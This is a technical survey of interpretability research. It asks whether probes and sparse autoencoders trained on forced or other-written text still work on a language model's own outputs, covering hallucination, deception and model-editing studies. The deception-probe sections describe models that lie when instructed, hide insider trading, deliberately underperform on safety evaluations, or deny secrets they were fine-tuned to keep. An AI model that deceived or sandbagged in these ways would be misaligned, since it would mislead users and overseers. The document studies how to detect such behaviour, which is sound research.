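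Whether a passage is in French, mentions aquariums or contradicts a source document depends only on its words and context, so the label remains correct when another model reads it. Other properties depend on why the text was written. A wrong answer on a test may come from ignorance or from deliberate underperformance, and agreement with a user may be flattery or an honest opinion. Since the same words fit both explanations, the label describes the model that wrote them. When a different model reads the passage, its hidden states may represent deception as a topic, much as they do when it reads a novel about a con man.

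Researchers often try to create the intention with an instruction. They tell the model to lie and force a false sentence, or tell it to be honest and force a true one. If the model would normally obey, all four possible combinations look like this:

| Instruction | Forced sentence | False? | Told to lie? | Likely from this model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | True | No | No | Yes |
| Be honest | False | Yes | No | No |
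| Lie | True | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | False | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the top and bottom rows, the labels "false" and "told to lie" always match, so no amount of data from those rows alone can show which one a probe has learned. The middle rows separate the two labels, but there the model reads sentences it would probably not have written. Only the bottom row resembles a lie that the model chose, and even there someone else may have picked the particular falsehood.

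*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls such complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a simple game. A model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. With a rival they are always opposite, and the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one because reversing the labels reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative example.

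A low score can therefore be misleading. In a Gemma-2-9B model that reinforcement learning had trained to deceive every rival, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which might suggest that the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still recoverable. The second probe also had more data, including labelled rival trials, so the difference isn't entirely due to separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu's probes read the state just before the answer, so the ambiguity comes only from the choice of labels and not from forced text.

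Forced answers can help break such a confound. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as a helpful assistant and half as one of fifteen personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this dataset, the system prompt alone predicts whether an answer is true, so in another test they forced both the true and the false answer under the persona's prompt. The model had originally given the false answer under that prompt and the true one under a different prompt. Many existing probes failed this test.

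Von Klinski and colleagues tested what those probes track instead by building cases in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another, a scoring rule rewards false answers in earlier examples, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one. A third gives the model a persona with a private false belief that it may or may not express. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

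They label a flat-earther persona's false statement a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even though it agrees with the persona. They reason that users see the same false content whatever the cause. This label is sensible for a monitor meant to catch falsehoods, but it would be wrong for a study of whether the model intends to mislead, since an actor who plays a flat-earther on request isn't necessarily deceiving anyone.

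*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that deception probes detect intent rather than patterns tied to particular content. It trains its probes on short true and false statements and tests them on responses that Gemma 2 9B generated itself, which is the right kind of test data for a claim about intent. However, evidence against content-specific patterns doesn't show that the probes detect intent, because a probe can ignore what a sentence is about and still follow the instruction or the likelihood of the words.

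The more direct solution is to let the model produce the falsehood. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. For some of them, the researchers create a long conversation in which the assistant behaves disreputably, then have the model generate the final turn. That turn is often a lie, and it is on-policy in that context. This method takes more work than forcing a ready-made sentence, and someone still has to establish that the model knew its statement was false. The researchers filter the labels with language-model judges and estimate that 0.74% are wrong.

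### What a forced answer gives away

Forced text can also supply the information that a researcher wants to find in the model. The clearest evidence comes from model editing, which changes a model's weights to correct a fact. Researchers often test an edit by forcing the correct answer and checking whether the model ranks each token of that answer first. But when the model predicts the second token, it has already been given the first. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* points out, a model that has read "Massachusetts" is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

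To measure how much credit a model can get in this way, the same paper tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions where the model's free answer disagreed with the reference answer. Under teacher forcing, the model still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly, although it almost never got a whole answer right. Some of those tokens may be common words that are easy to guess, but guessing them also relies on information from the supplied answer rather than knowledge of the fact.

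Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that editing methods with success rates of about 96% under the usual test averaged 38.5% in realistic question answering. The realistic test also changes the prompt, the stopping rule and the scoring, so the drop has several causes. In controlled experiments on Llama-3-8B, the researchers changed one of these factors at a time. The table gives averages over five editing methods, calculated from the paper's scores.

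| Change in the test | Question alone | Question with task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer tokens → the model's own tokens | 97.1% → 93.1% | 80.5% → 61.3% |
| Stop at the correct length → stop naturally | 90.6% → 29.8% | 54.5% → 34.4% |

Revealing the correct answer's length mattered more than revealing its words, especially when the prompt contained only the question. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating it. Others answered correctly and then added something false. A test that stops at the length of the correct answer misses both problems. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure because forcing the correct tokens prevents errors from accumulating.

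These experiments measured outputs, but the same information enters the hidden states. A probe on the state at "Technology" can read the answer from the supplied words, just as a probe on a forced lie can detect the false word. Choosing the state at the last token of the response also relies on the external writer's decision about where to stop. The model might have continued for another paragraph, which would put that state in the middle of its answer.

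The hidden state just before the first answer token contains no information from the forced response, so it can show what the model was likely to say. After that point, it becomes harder to separate what the model already knew or planned from what it picked up from the forced words.

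## Do probes trained on external responses work on the model's own outputs?

The most direct test is to train one probe on external responses and another on the model's own, and score both on the model's own. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison with Llama-2-13B. The probes are trained to detect hallucinations in three tasks where the answer should stay within a source given in the prompt: summarising a news article, continuing a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes.

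To get the model's own responses, CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B do each task, and three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make the answer faithful to its source. The external responses were reference answers written by people. For summarization, the researchers used BUMP, an existing dataset of reference summaries that people had edited to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, they kept the reference answer and changed the source so that the two no longer matched. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the facts behind the conversations, with a good deal of manual correction, and they removed or replaced random attributes in the restaurant data.

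### Four pairings on Llama 2

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flags. F1 is high only if both are high.

| Method | Tested on | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on own responses | Own | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
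| Probe trained on external responses | Own | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on own responses | External | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Probe trained on external responses | External | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Tuned coin | Own | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Average log-probability | Own | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

This kind of probe falls from 0.99 to 0.71 on the model's own restaurant descriptions. A researcher who had only external responses would see the fourth row and conclude that the probes were excellent.

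The coin flags each answer as hallucinated with a fixed probability $p$. If a share $b$ of the answers is hallucinated, the coin's precision is $b$ and its recall is $p$, so its F1 is $2bp/(b+p)$. F1 rises with $p$, so the best coin flags every answer and scores $2b/(1+b)$. About 54% of the restaurant descriptions contained a hallucination, which gives 0.70, close to the 0.71 in the table. The probe trained on external responses therefore did no better on these descriptions than flagging all of them.

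The externally trained probe scored lower on summaries than on dialogue, but it beat the coin baseline by more. Only 28% of the model's summaries contained a hallucination, so the coin scored 0.43. The probe's 0.66 is a clear gain, even though its training set was smaller than the one used for the probe trained on the model's own responses. In the dialogue task, where the hallucination rate was 70%, the gain over the coin was only 0.04.

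The last row of the table shows the results of using only the model's average log-probability for the answer, which is the negative of average surprisal. In all three tasks, this did about as well as the probes trained on external responses. Those probes may have learned little beyond surprisal, but similar scores don't prove it, because two methods can reach the same F1 by flagging different answers.

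F1 also depends on the probe's classification threshold. A probe can rank the answers correctly and still score badly because its outputs have all shifted to one side of the threshold. Some of the loss on the model's own responses may therefore come from a misplaced threshold, which a modest number of labelled own responses could correct. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would have distinguished a misplaced threshold from worse ranking.

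The most extreme failure is the F1 of 0.17 in the third row. About half of the external summaries contained an error, so the probe found fewer than a fifth of the summaries with errors. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that BUMP defines an error differently from their annotators. In the other two tasks, probes trained on the model's own responses worked nearly as well on external responses, or better. What they learned applied to both kinds of text and was broader than what the externally trained probes learned.

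### What else changed between the two datasets

Teacher forcing does not explain the drop from the first row to the second, because replaying the model's own answers uses it too. The two sets of answers differ in several ways at once. People wrote the external answers, including the faithful ones, and a model wrote the others. The kinds of error also differ, since an attribute swapped at random is unlike a mistake a model makes while writing. In two tasks the source had also been altered, so the prompt itself may be odd.

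In another experiment in the same paper, CH-Wang and colleagues ran the 13B model's answers through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B and trained new probes on each model's hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three sizes, although all the answers were external to the 7B and 70B models.

This is good evidence that a model's hidden states can reveal an error the model did not make. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the training and test answers all came from the 13B model. The three models also belong to one family, so the 13B model's text was probably fairly likely under the other two. Still, the external answers in this experiment contained natural errors under a single set of labels, and the large drop did not appear. This suggests that the drop came mainly from how the synthetic data was constructed.

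### Does it help to have written the text?

For some labels, the model that wrote a response might have no advantage over a model that reads it. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect unsupported claims in RAGTruth, using three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, none of which had written the responses. Each model read the source passages, the question and the response as one plain document, outside any assistant turn. The probe used the average state over the response tokens from a middle layer.

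The probes' AUROC on held-out responses was between 0.879 and 0.894. Part of this comes from mixing three tasks with error rates from 17.8% to 64.3%. With those rates, a classifier that knew only a response's task would reach about 0.73. Within single tasks, the probes scored between 0.770 and 0.880, and summaries were the hardest for every reader. The same models scored only 0.418 to 0.728 when asked directly whether a response contained unsupported claims, though Rathmayr and colleagues tried just one wording of the question.

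RAGTruth contains responses from six models, including GPT-4 and four open models, so the researchers could also leave one model's responses out of the training data and test on them. In the strictest version, they also removed the test prompts from training. AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models. Testing on a new dataset hurt performance more than testing on a new model's responses. On HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, the same probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth summaries.

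For a model reading the responses, a probe on the last state before the response scored about 0.52, close to guessing, whereas a model's prompt states can predict whether its own answer will be right. All six models had answered every prompt, so the reading model's state before a response cannot show which of them would go wrong. The score is still surprisingly low, because the task can be identified from the prompt. Perhaps the 5,000 responses in this part of the study came mostly from one task.

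Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on any writer's own states, so their scores can't show how much worse probes do on a reader's states. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared probes on the writer's and reader's states for the same text. The probes had to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. Such tokens are very rare, so Gupta and Buscaldi measured the area under the precision–recall curve. On this measure, random guessing scores the share of positive tokens, which is 0.005 here.

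Gupta and Buscaldi ran Mistral-7B's answers through both Mistral and SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared the two models' hidden states. Mistral's states gave the better score with two of five classifiers and SmolLM2's with the other three, and their best scores were 0.221 and 0.242 respectively. Gupta and Buscaldi take this as evidence that a model's detection of its own errors is not the upper limit. But the test set held only 57 such tokens and they trained each classifier once, so it is safer to conclude that Mistral's own states had no clear advantage. The gap was larger when Gemma 2 2B processed SmolLM2's answers, with a score of 0.471 against 0.362 for SmolLM2's own states, but Gemma is also the more capable model.

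### Invented names, dates and citations

In these studies, the answer should follow a source in the prompt, so a reader can find errors by comparing the two. There is no such source when a model invents a court case from memory. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag such inventions token by token in long answers. Five chat models wrote the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. The labels are noisy. A human agreed with 84% of fifty sampled labels, and the labelling procedure found 80.6% of the errors planted in a test and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

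Obeso and colleagues used linear probes, like those described earlier, and probes that add LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the layers below the probe. The adapters change the hidden states that the probe reads.

| Test set, answers by the model under study | Linear, Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | Linear, Llama-3.3-70B | LoRA, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
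| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Medical answers, not in training | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics, not in training | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The scores are AUROCs on the model's own answers, but most of the training answers came from other models. Obeso and colleagues pooled about 25,000 answers from all five models. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 10,000 of them and Llama-3.3-70B wrote 9,000, so 60% and 64% of the training answers were external for these two models. On long factual answers, the probes still scored much higher than perplexity, which scored 0.760 for the smaller model and 0.706 for the larger, so the probes had learned more than how unlikely the words were.

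In a smaller experiment, Obeso and colleagues tested whether external answers alone are enough, which pooling leaves open. They trained one probe for Mistral-Small-24B on its own answers and another on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. This is the closest experiment here to a clean test of transfer, because both models answered the same kinds of prompts and their answers were labelled by the same procedure. However, it covers only one pair of models, and noisy labels pull both scores towards 0.5, which can make a real gap look smaller.

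Obeso and colleagues also tested the reverse, training LoRA probes for each of the five models on that model's own answers and testing them on the other four models' answers. Scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models scored higher regardless of which model wrote the text, but every probe had more difficulty with text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a true statement by a larger one. If so, a more capable model's answers could be poor training data for a probe on a small model, because the labels depend on facts that the small model's hidden states do not contain.

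The type of answer affected probe scores more than who wrote it. Linear probes trained only on Llama-3.1-8B's short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on its long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. A probe trained entirely on a model's own responses can therefore do worse on that model than one trained on another writer's responses, if those responses come from the task being tested.

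Other researchers have already reused the annotated answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear and multilayer probes on them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reports a clear improvement over entropy and perplexity. This improvement shows that the data is useful, but only a comparison with a probe trained on Qwen's own answers could show whether, and by how much, the reuse makes detection worse.

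### Deception probes trained on forced statements

Unlike whether a citation exists, whether a statement is deceptive depends on the speaker's intention, which forced text does not supply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, nevertheless trained deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on forced statements. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reuses their method and describes it in detail. The training set has 306 pairs. Each pair uses the same true statement twice, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one.

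The statement has the same wording in both conditions, so the probe can't separate them by vocabulary or style. However, neither condition contains a lie, and an obedient model would seldom write a true statement after being told to be dishonest. The probe could therefore learn to detect the instruction, how unlikely the statement is after that instruction, or a readiness to deceive.

Testing on generated responses can rule out some of these possibilities. A model usually assigns high probability to the words of its own deceptive answer, so a probe that had learned only to detect improbable text should fail. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested on scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best of their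 methods at distinguishing deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. That result favours transfer, but the comparison is fairly easy, because a conversation about insider trading differs from an unrelated chat in subject as well as honesty. Honest responses in the same scenario are a harder control. Each of eight earlier lie detectors also failed at least once in tests by von Klinski and colleagues, which is another reason for caution.

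Training a probe on the model's own lies preserves the choice to lie, which forced statements remove, but brings back the problem that wording can vary. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studies Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in honest and deceptive conditions that differ only in the system prompt. It warns that the prompts may also change the model's style and that a probe can learn the style without learning anything about deception, which it calls an inherent limitation of all such contrastive datasets. Success with both forced and generated statements would be stronger evidence that a probe detects deception.

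Later work checks more carefully that the model actually lied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on replies from Liars' Bench, a dataset of language models' honest and dishonest answers. In the training portion, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answers correctly. This rule excludes wrong answers that come from ignorance and replies in which the model ignored the instruction to deceive, which would have been labelled dishonest in the forced pairs.

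Both that study and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) then test their probes on kinds of lie that differ from the training data. In one test, the model must convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. Another test puts multiple-choice questions about biosecurity or cybersecurity in a harmful context, where the model may pick an answer that contradicts what it says elsewhere. The lies and honest answers in this test don't differ in whether the model was told to lie, so a probe that had only learned to detect that instruction should fail. A third test asks the model open-ended questions about itself, again in a harmful context. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also includes models fine-tuned to know the user's gender and keep it secret, which lie by denying that they know it.

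These tests vary the kind of lie more than the source of the training text. To measure how much training on forced statements hurts a probe's performance, a researcher would have to train one probe on forced statements and another on the model's own lies, then score both on the same unseen lies. The data for this comparison is limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* includes three further kinds of lie, but only Llama has examples of all three. Mistral and Qwen each have examples of two, and Gemma has examples of one.

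### Sparse autoencoders trained on a model's own text

A probe needs labels, and the choice of labels can itself cause a failure. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, called features, which researchers then try to interpret. For a hidden state $x$ it computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = f W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}},$$

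where TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. For GPT-2 Small, a state of 768 numbers becomes a vector of 12,288 features, of which only 48 are active at any token.

The dictionary an autoencoder learns depends on the text that produced the hidden states, and researchers usually take that text from the web. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) instead used text generated by each model, prompting it with only the beginning-of-text token and collecting about 100 million tokens. To judge a training set, they trained two autoencoders on it from different random starting points, matched their features one to one, and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If the features reflect the model itself, both autoencoders should learn many of the same ones.

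| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.715 | 0.291 |
| Written by the other Pythia model | 0.689 | 0.229 |
| Alpaca instructions | 0.714 | 0.223 |
| Open-Instruct instructions | 0.713 | 0.221 |
| FLAN instructions | 0.611 | 0.128 |

Pythia 2.8B's own text gave clearly more shared features than any alternative, including text from a smaller model trained on the same data. For Pythia 1.4B, two of the instruction datasets did practically as well as the model's own text. Each entry comes from a single pair of runs, so the smallest differences are not meaningful.

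The result reversed in comparisons with web text. In five further models, autoencoders trained on the model's own text shared fewer features than those trained on The Pile, a large public text collection. In four of the five, they also shared fewer than those trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of features in common was 0.184 for its own text, 0.222 for The Pile and 0.225 for FineWeb. Cho and colleagues think that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models can do, while the generated text was too narrow. For instance, the first tokens of Gemma 2B's texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

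Autoencoders trained on the models' own text did better on other measures. Classifiers using their features outperformed those using features from web-trained autoencoders in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, fewer of their features responded frequently to random token sequences, which Cho and colleagues take as a sign that a feature is spurious. Agreement between two runs is an imperfect measure of quality, since both can find the same artefact of the training text.

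One would expect a mixed result from these models. None had chat training, so web text is close to what they learned to write. The text they generated was on-policy, but it had no prompt and so was not a response to anything. Cho and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned models, whose answers are much less like web pages. An autoencoder trained on web text might miss features that matter mainly in the assistant's turn, but these experiments could not have detected that.

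### Where transfer held and where it failed

The successful transfers involve labels that the model reading the text can check against the prompt or its own knowledge. The external text came from other language models doing the same task, the mistakes in it arose during that task, and the same labeling rules applied to every writer. Under these conditions, changing which model wrote the training text lowered AUROC by about 0.02 or less, both for invented entities and for claims unsupported by a source. Probes trained on one model's answers to factual questions typically scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their results on that model's own answers when applied to another model's answers.

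The probes that failed were trained on a different kind of data. In CH-Wang and colleagues' restaurant task, the errors came from random changes to the attributes, and in many deception datasets, the lies differ from the honest answers in the instruction given to the model. A probe can learn to detect these changes or instructions, which may not appear in the model's own mistakes or unprompted lies. Training on the model's own outputs doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer either, since probes trained on a model's trivia answers can fail on the same model's long answers.

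Almost all the encouraging figures come from using one chat model's text in place of another's. They don't extend to human writing or edited answers, for which CH-Wang and colleagues' three tasks remain the most direct evidence.

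## Do patterns across a whole response or conversation survive forcing?

A probe makes a prediction from one hidden state or an average of several. Other claims concern how hidden states change over a text, for example that a model recalls facts before it describes a scene, or that after several turns of conversation it no longer treats a certain claim as false. Two studies from 2026 tested such patterns on text the model had not written, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, a pattern across 128 tokens disappeared when a different model read the text, while in the other, a change across a conversation appeared even when another model had written the script.

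### Comparing descriptions with pictures

The 128-token pattern comes from *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, by Sophie Wang, Phillip Isola and Brian Cheung of MIT. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images, but not the images, and asked it to imagine what it would look like to see each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens for each caption, and the researchers took its last-layer state at every token. They compared these states with those that DINOv2, a model trained only on images, produced from the images themselves.

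The vectors of two different models have no dimensions in common, but we can still compare which scenes each model places close together. Suppose three of the captions are for a power station, a factory and a plate of fried rice. DINOv2 will probably place the first two pictures near each other and the third further away. If the language model's states for the three descriptions have the same arrangement, the two models are aligned on these scenes. Kernel alignment extends this to every pair of scenes by comparing the two models' full tables of similarities, called kernels. The score is again CKA, corrected so that unrelated kernels score about zero.

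Each description has 128 states, so *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) computed alignment both for each token's state alone and for the running average up to that token, $\bar{h}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} h_s$. On Qwen3's own text, the running average rose to 0.41, while the best single token reached 0.29. An average over the prompt's tokens reached only 0.18. By a simpler measure, the ten scenes nearest to a description and the ten nearest to its picture had about 15% in common, compared with 1% by chance. These modest figures may be partly due to the captions, which the paper describes as short and noisy.

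The single-token curve rose and fell in regular patterns that the researchers call phases. Qwen3 typically wrote a stock opening, repeated the request, wrote that it would recall what it knew, and then described the scene. Alignment rose as the text became more specific to the scene. Five runs with different random seeds produced different wording but almost the same curve, with a typical standard deviation of 0.005.

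### Two writers and two readers

The researchers also had OLMo3-7B-Think write descriptions, then had each model read both sets, to test whether these phases come from the text or from the model reading it. The table shows how the running average changed.

| Reader | On Qwen3-14B's text | On OLMo3-7B-Think's text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Rose steadily | Rose at first, then fell |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | Higher than on its own text | Improved with averaging |

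The phases in the single-token curves disappeared when the model reading the text had not written it. The researchers conclude that the phases depend on how a model processes its own generated tokens, and not on the text alone. The paper plots these curves without giving their values, so one can see the direction of each effect but can't calculate its size.

The first part of that conclusion is sound, because the same text gave different curves with different readers. The second part goes too far. In an appendix, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B produced very similar curves on the same generations, with the same phases and only a shift in overall level, even though at least one of them was reading text it had not written. When gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, read Qwen3-14B's text, the curve changed more, and adding tokens to the average no longer always helped. So phases can survive a change of reader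 within a model family, but they can fade when the reader comes from a different family.

This also follows from the identity argument, which rules out a phase that appears during writing but not in a replay. Any remaining difference would come from how models process a given text, and the Qwen3 models seem to do this similarly.

### How far text quality explains the result

OLMo3 aligned better on Qwen3's descriptions than on its own, which suggests that reading its own text was not a large advantage. The researchers think this is because Qwen3, the stronger model, writes text that reflects the scene more accurately. That seems likely for these captions, because many do little more than name something, and a model that doesn't know what the name refers to can't describe it.

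Their example is the caption "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down". OLMo3 wrote that the station was near Toronto, while Qwen3 correctly placed it in Dublin. The researchers suggest that errors like this conflict with Qwen3's internal state, which would explain why its alignment fell on OLMo3's later tokens. OLMo3's own alignment kept rising on the same text, which counts against the simpler explanation that the text moved away from the picture and would lower any model's alignment. This favours an explanation based on the information each model has, since an error can hardly conflict with information that OLMo3 lacks.

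The pairs of models from different families also fit that explanation. Averaging stopped helping when Qwen3 read the weaker OLMo3 and when gpt-oss-20B, which the researchers believe to be the stronger model, read Qwen3. It kept helping when OLMo3 read Qwen3. But the evidence is only a handful of curves and one quoted mistake, and the researchers did not report how many descriptions contained errors or whether the fall was confined to those. The quoted mistake is also a weak example, because a closed power station looks much the same in Ontario as in Ireland. A separate score for the descriptions that OLMo3 got right would be far more informative.

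There is better evidence that the content of a text affects its overall alignment. An earlier study, *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), rewrote 256-token descriptions by Qwen3-32B to remove words for sights, sounds and other sensations. Alignment with both an image model and an audio model dropped significantly. Adding ten random visual words to each caption also lowered alignment, so visual vocabulary was not enough by itself. For the present purpose, the rewriting experiment is flawed because it changed two things at once: it removed the sensory words and turned the model's own text into edited text. A rewrite that kept the sensory words would show how much of the drop came from the editing.

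Quality and content can explain why one set of descriptions has a higher curve than another, but not why Qwen3's phases disappeared when OLMo3 read the same words.

### A forced phrase that raised alignment

The MIT researchers also produced a phase on purpose. With its thinking mode turned off, Qwen3-14B answers more directly, in one case opening with something like "Visualizing the Poolbeg Generating Station". When they put "Let me recall what I know" in front of such answers, alignment jumped at those words, although they contain no information about any scene.

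This result supports the use of teacher forcing, because the forced phrase had an effect like that of the recall phase in the model's own thinking, even though the model had not chosen the phrase here. The researchers take the jump as a sign that the phrase shifts the model's internal state towards the information it has stored about the scene. This is plausible for a model that has often written such phrases just before stating facts, and it would explain why another family of models reacts differently. But the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

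The jump could also come partly from how the score works. Alignment at a given token compares states across all 1,024 texts. Normally the texts have different words at that position, which adds differences that have little to do with the pictures. With the phrase inserted, every text has the same words there, so only the captions can make the states differ. Inserting an equally bland phrase unrelated to remembering, such as "Let me write this down now", would separate the two explanations. If the jump were the same, the word "recall" would have little to do with it.

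### Factuality over a conversation

The apparently conflicting result comes from Google DeepMind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with known answers. They asked each question at various points in a conversation, forced "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. Logistic regression on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, then gave them a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ along that direction, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, their margin is

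$$\sum_{q} \big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

Suppose a probe scores the factual answer to one question 3 and the false answer −2, a margin of 5. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the probe classifies the false answer as factual.

A short test showed how easily this can happen. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a probe on questions with no preceding conversation, then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers. The margin became negative. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data for the main experiments. The new probe had to recognise the factual answer whether or not the model was inclined to give it, so it is also less likely to have simply detected how surprising the answer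 was.

They then forced two conversations on Gemma, changing the assistant's name to Gemma in both. One was a published exchange between a person and another model about whether the model was conscious. The other was a script by Google's Gemini in which the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general facts, but in both conversations it became negative for questions about the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

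The margins appear only in plots, but the paper gives the accuracy of Gemma's answers:

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | 0% |

The flip appeared at around layer 24 to 26, as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted through the later layers. The stability of the general questions is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer partly by how well it performed on such questions after these conversations. But the contrast with the other questions held across layers, so the choice of layer can't have caused it.

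Other tests suggest that the assistant's role in a conversation matters as well as the topic. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side the model played. Lampinen and colleagues also placed stories in the assistant's turn, but these had a much weaker effect, even one in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. After the chakras conversation, one more exchange, in which the assistant criticised its earlier answers, moved the margin partway back, but not above zero.

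Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token before the answer, that could be used to steer Gemma toward "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. Steering along it made "Yes" less likely after the chakras conversation, but worked roughly as before after the consciousness conversation. A direction found in one context can therefore fail to steer the model as intended in another. However, this direction comes from a different position than the factuality probe, and the steering result is little evidence about what caused the flip.

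### The model's own conversation

Only one test compares a replayed script with a conversation that Gemma took part in. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation as closely as they could, with small edits where Gemma's replies required them. The margin for consciousness questions flipped again. They describe the changes in the two conversations as qualitatively similar but give no figures for the difference. The test shows that another model's text can produce a flip but isn't required for one. It doesn't show that the two conversations have equally strong effects, and there is no such comparison for the chakras conversation.

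They measured factuality on forced answers in both versions and changed only who wrote the earlier turns. The result therefore supports using someone else's conversation as context for a fixed set of test answers, but it doesn't show that states on forced answers match those on answers the model would choose.

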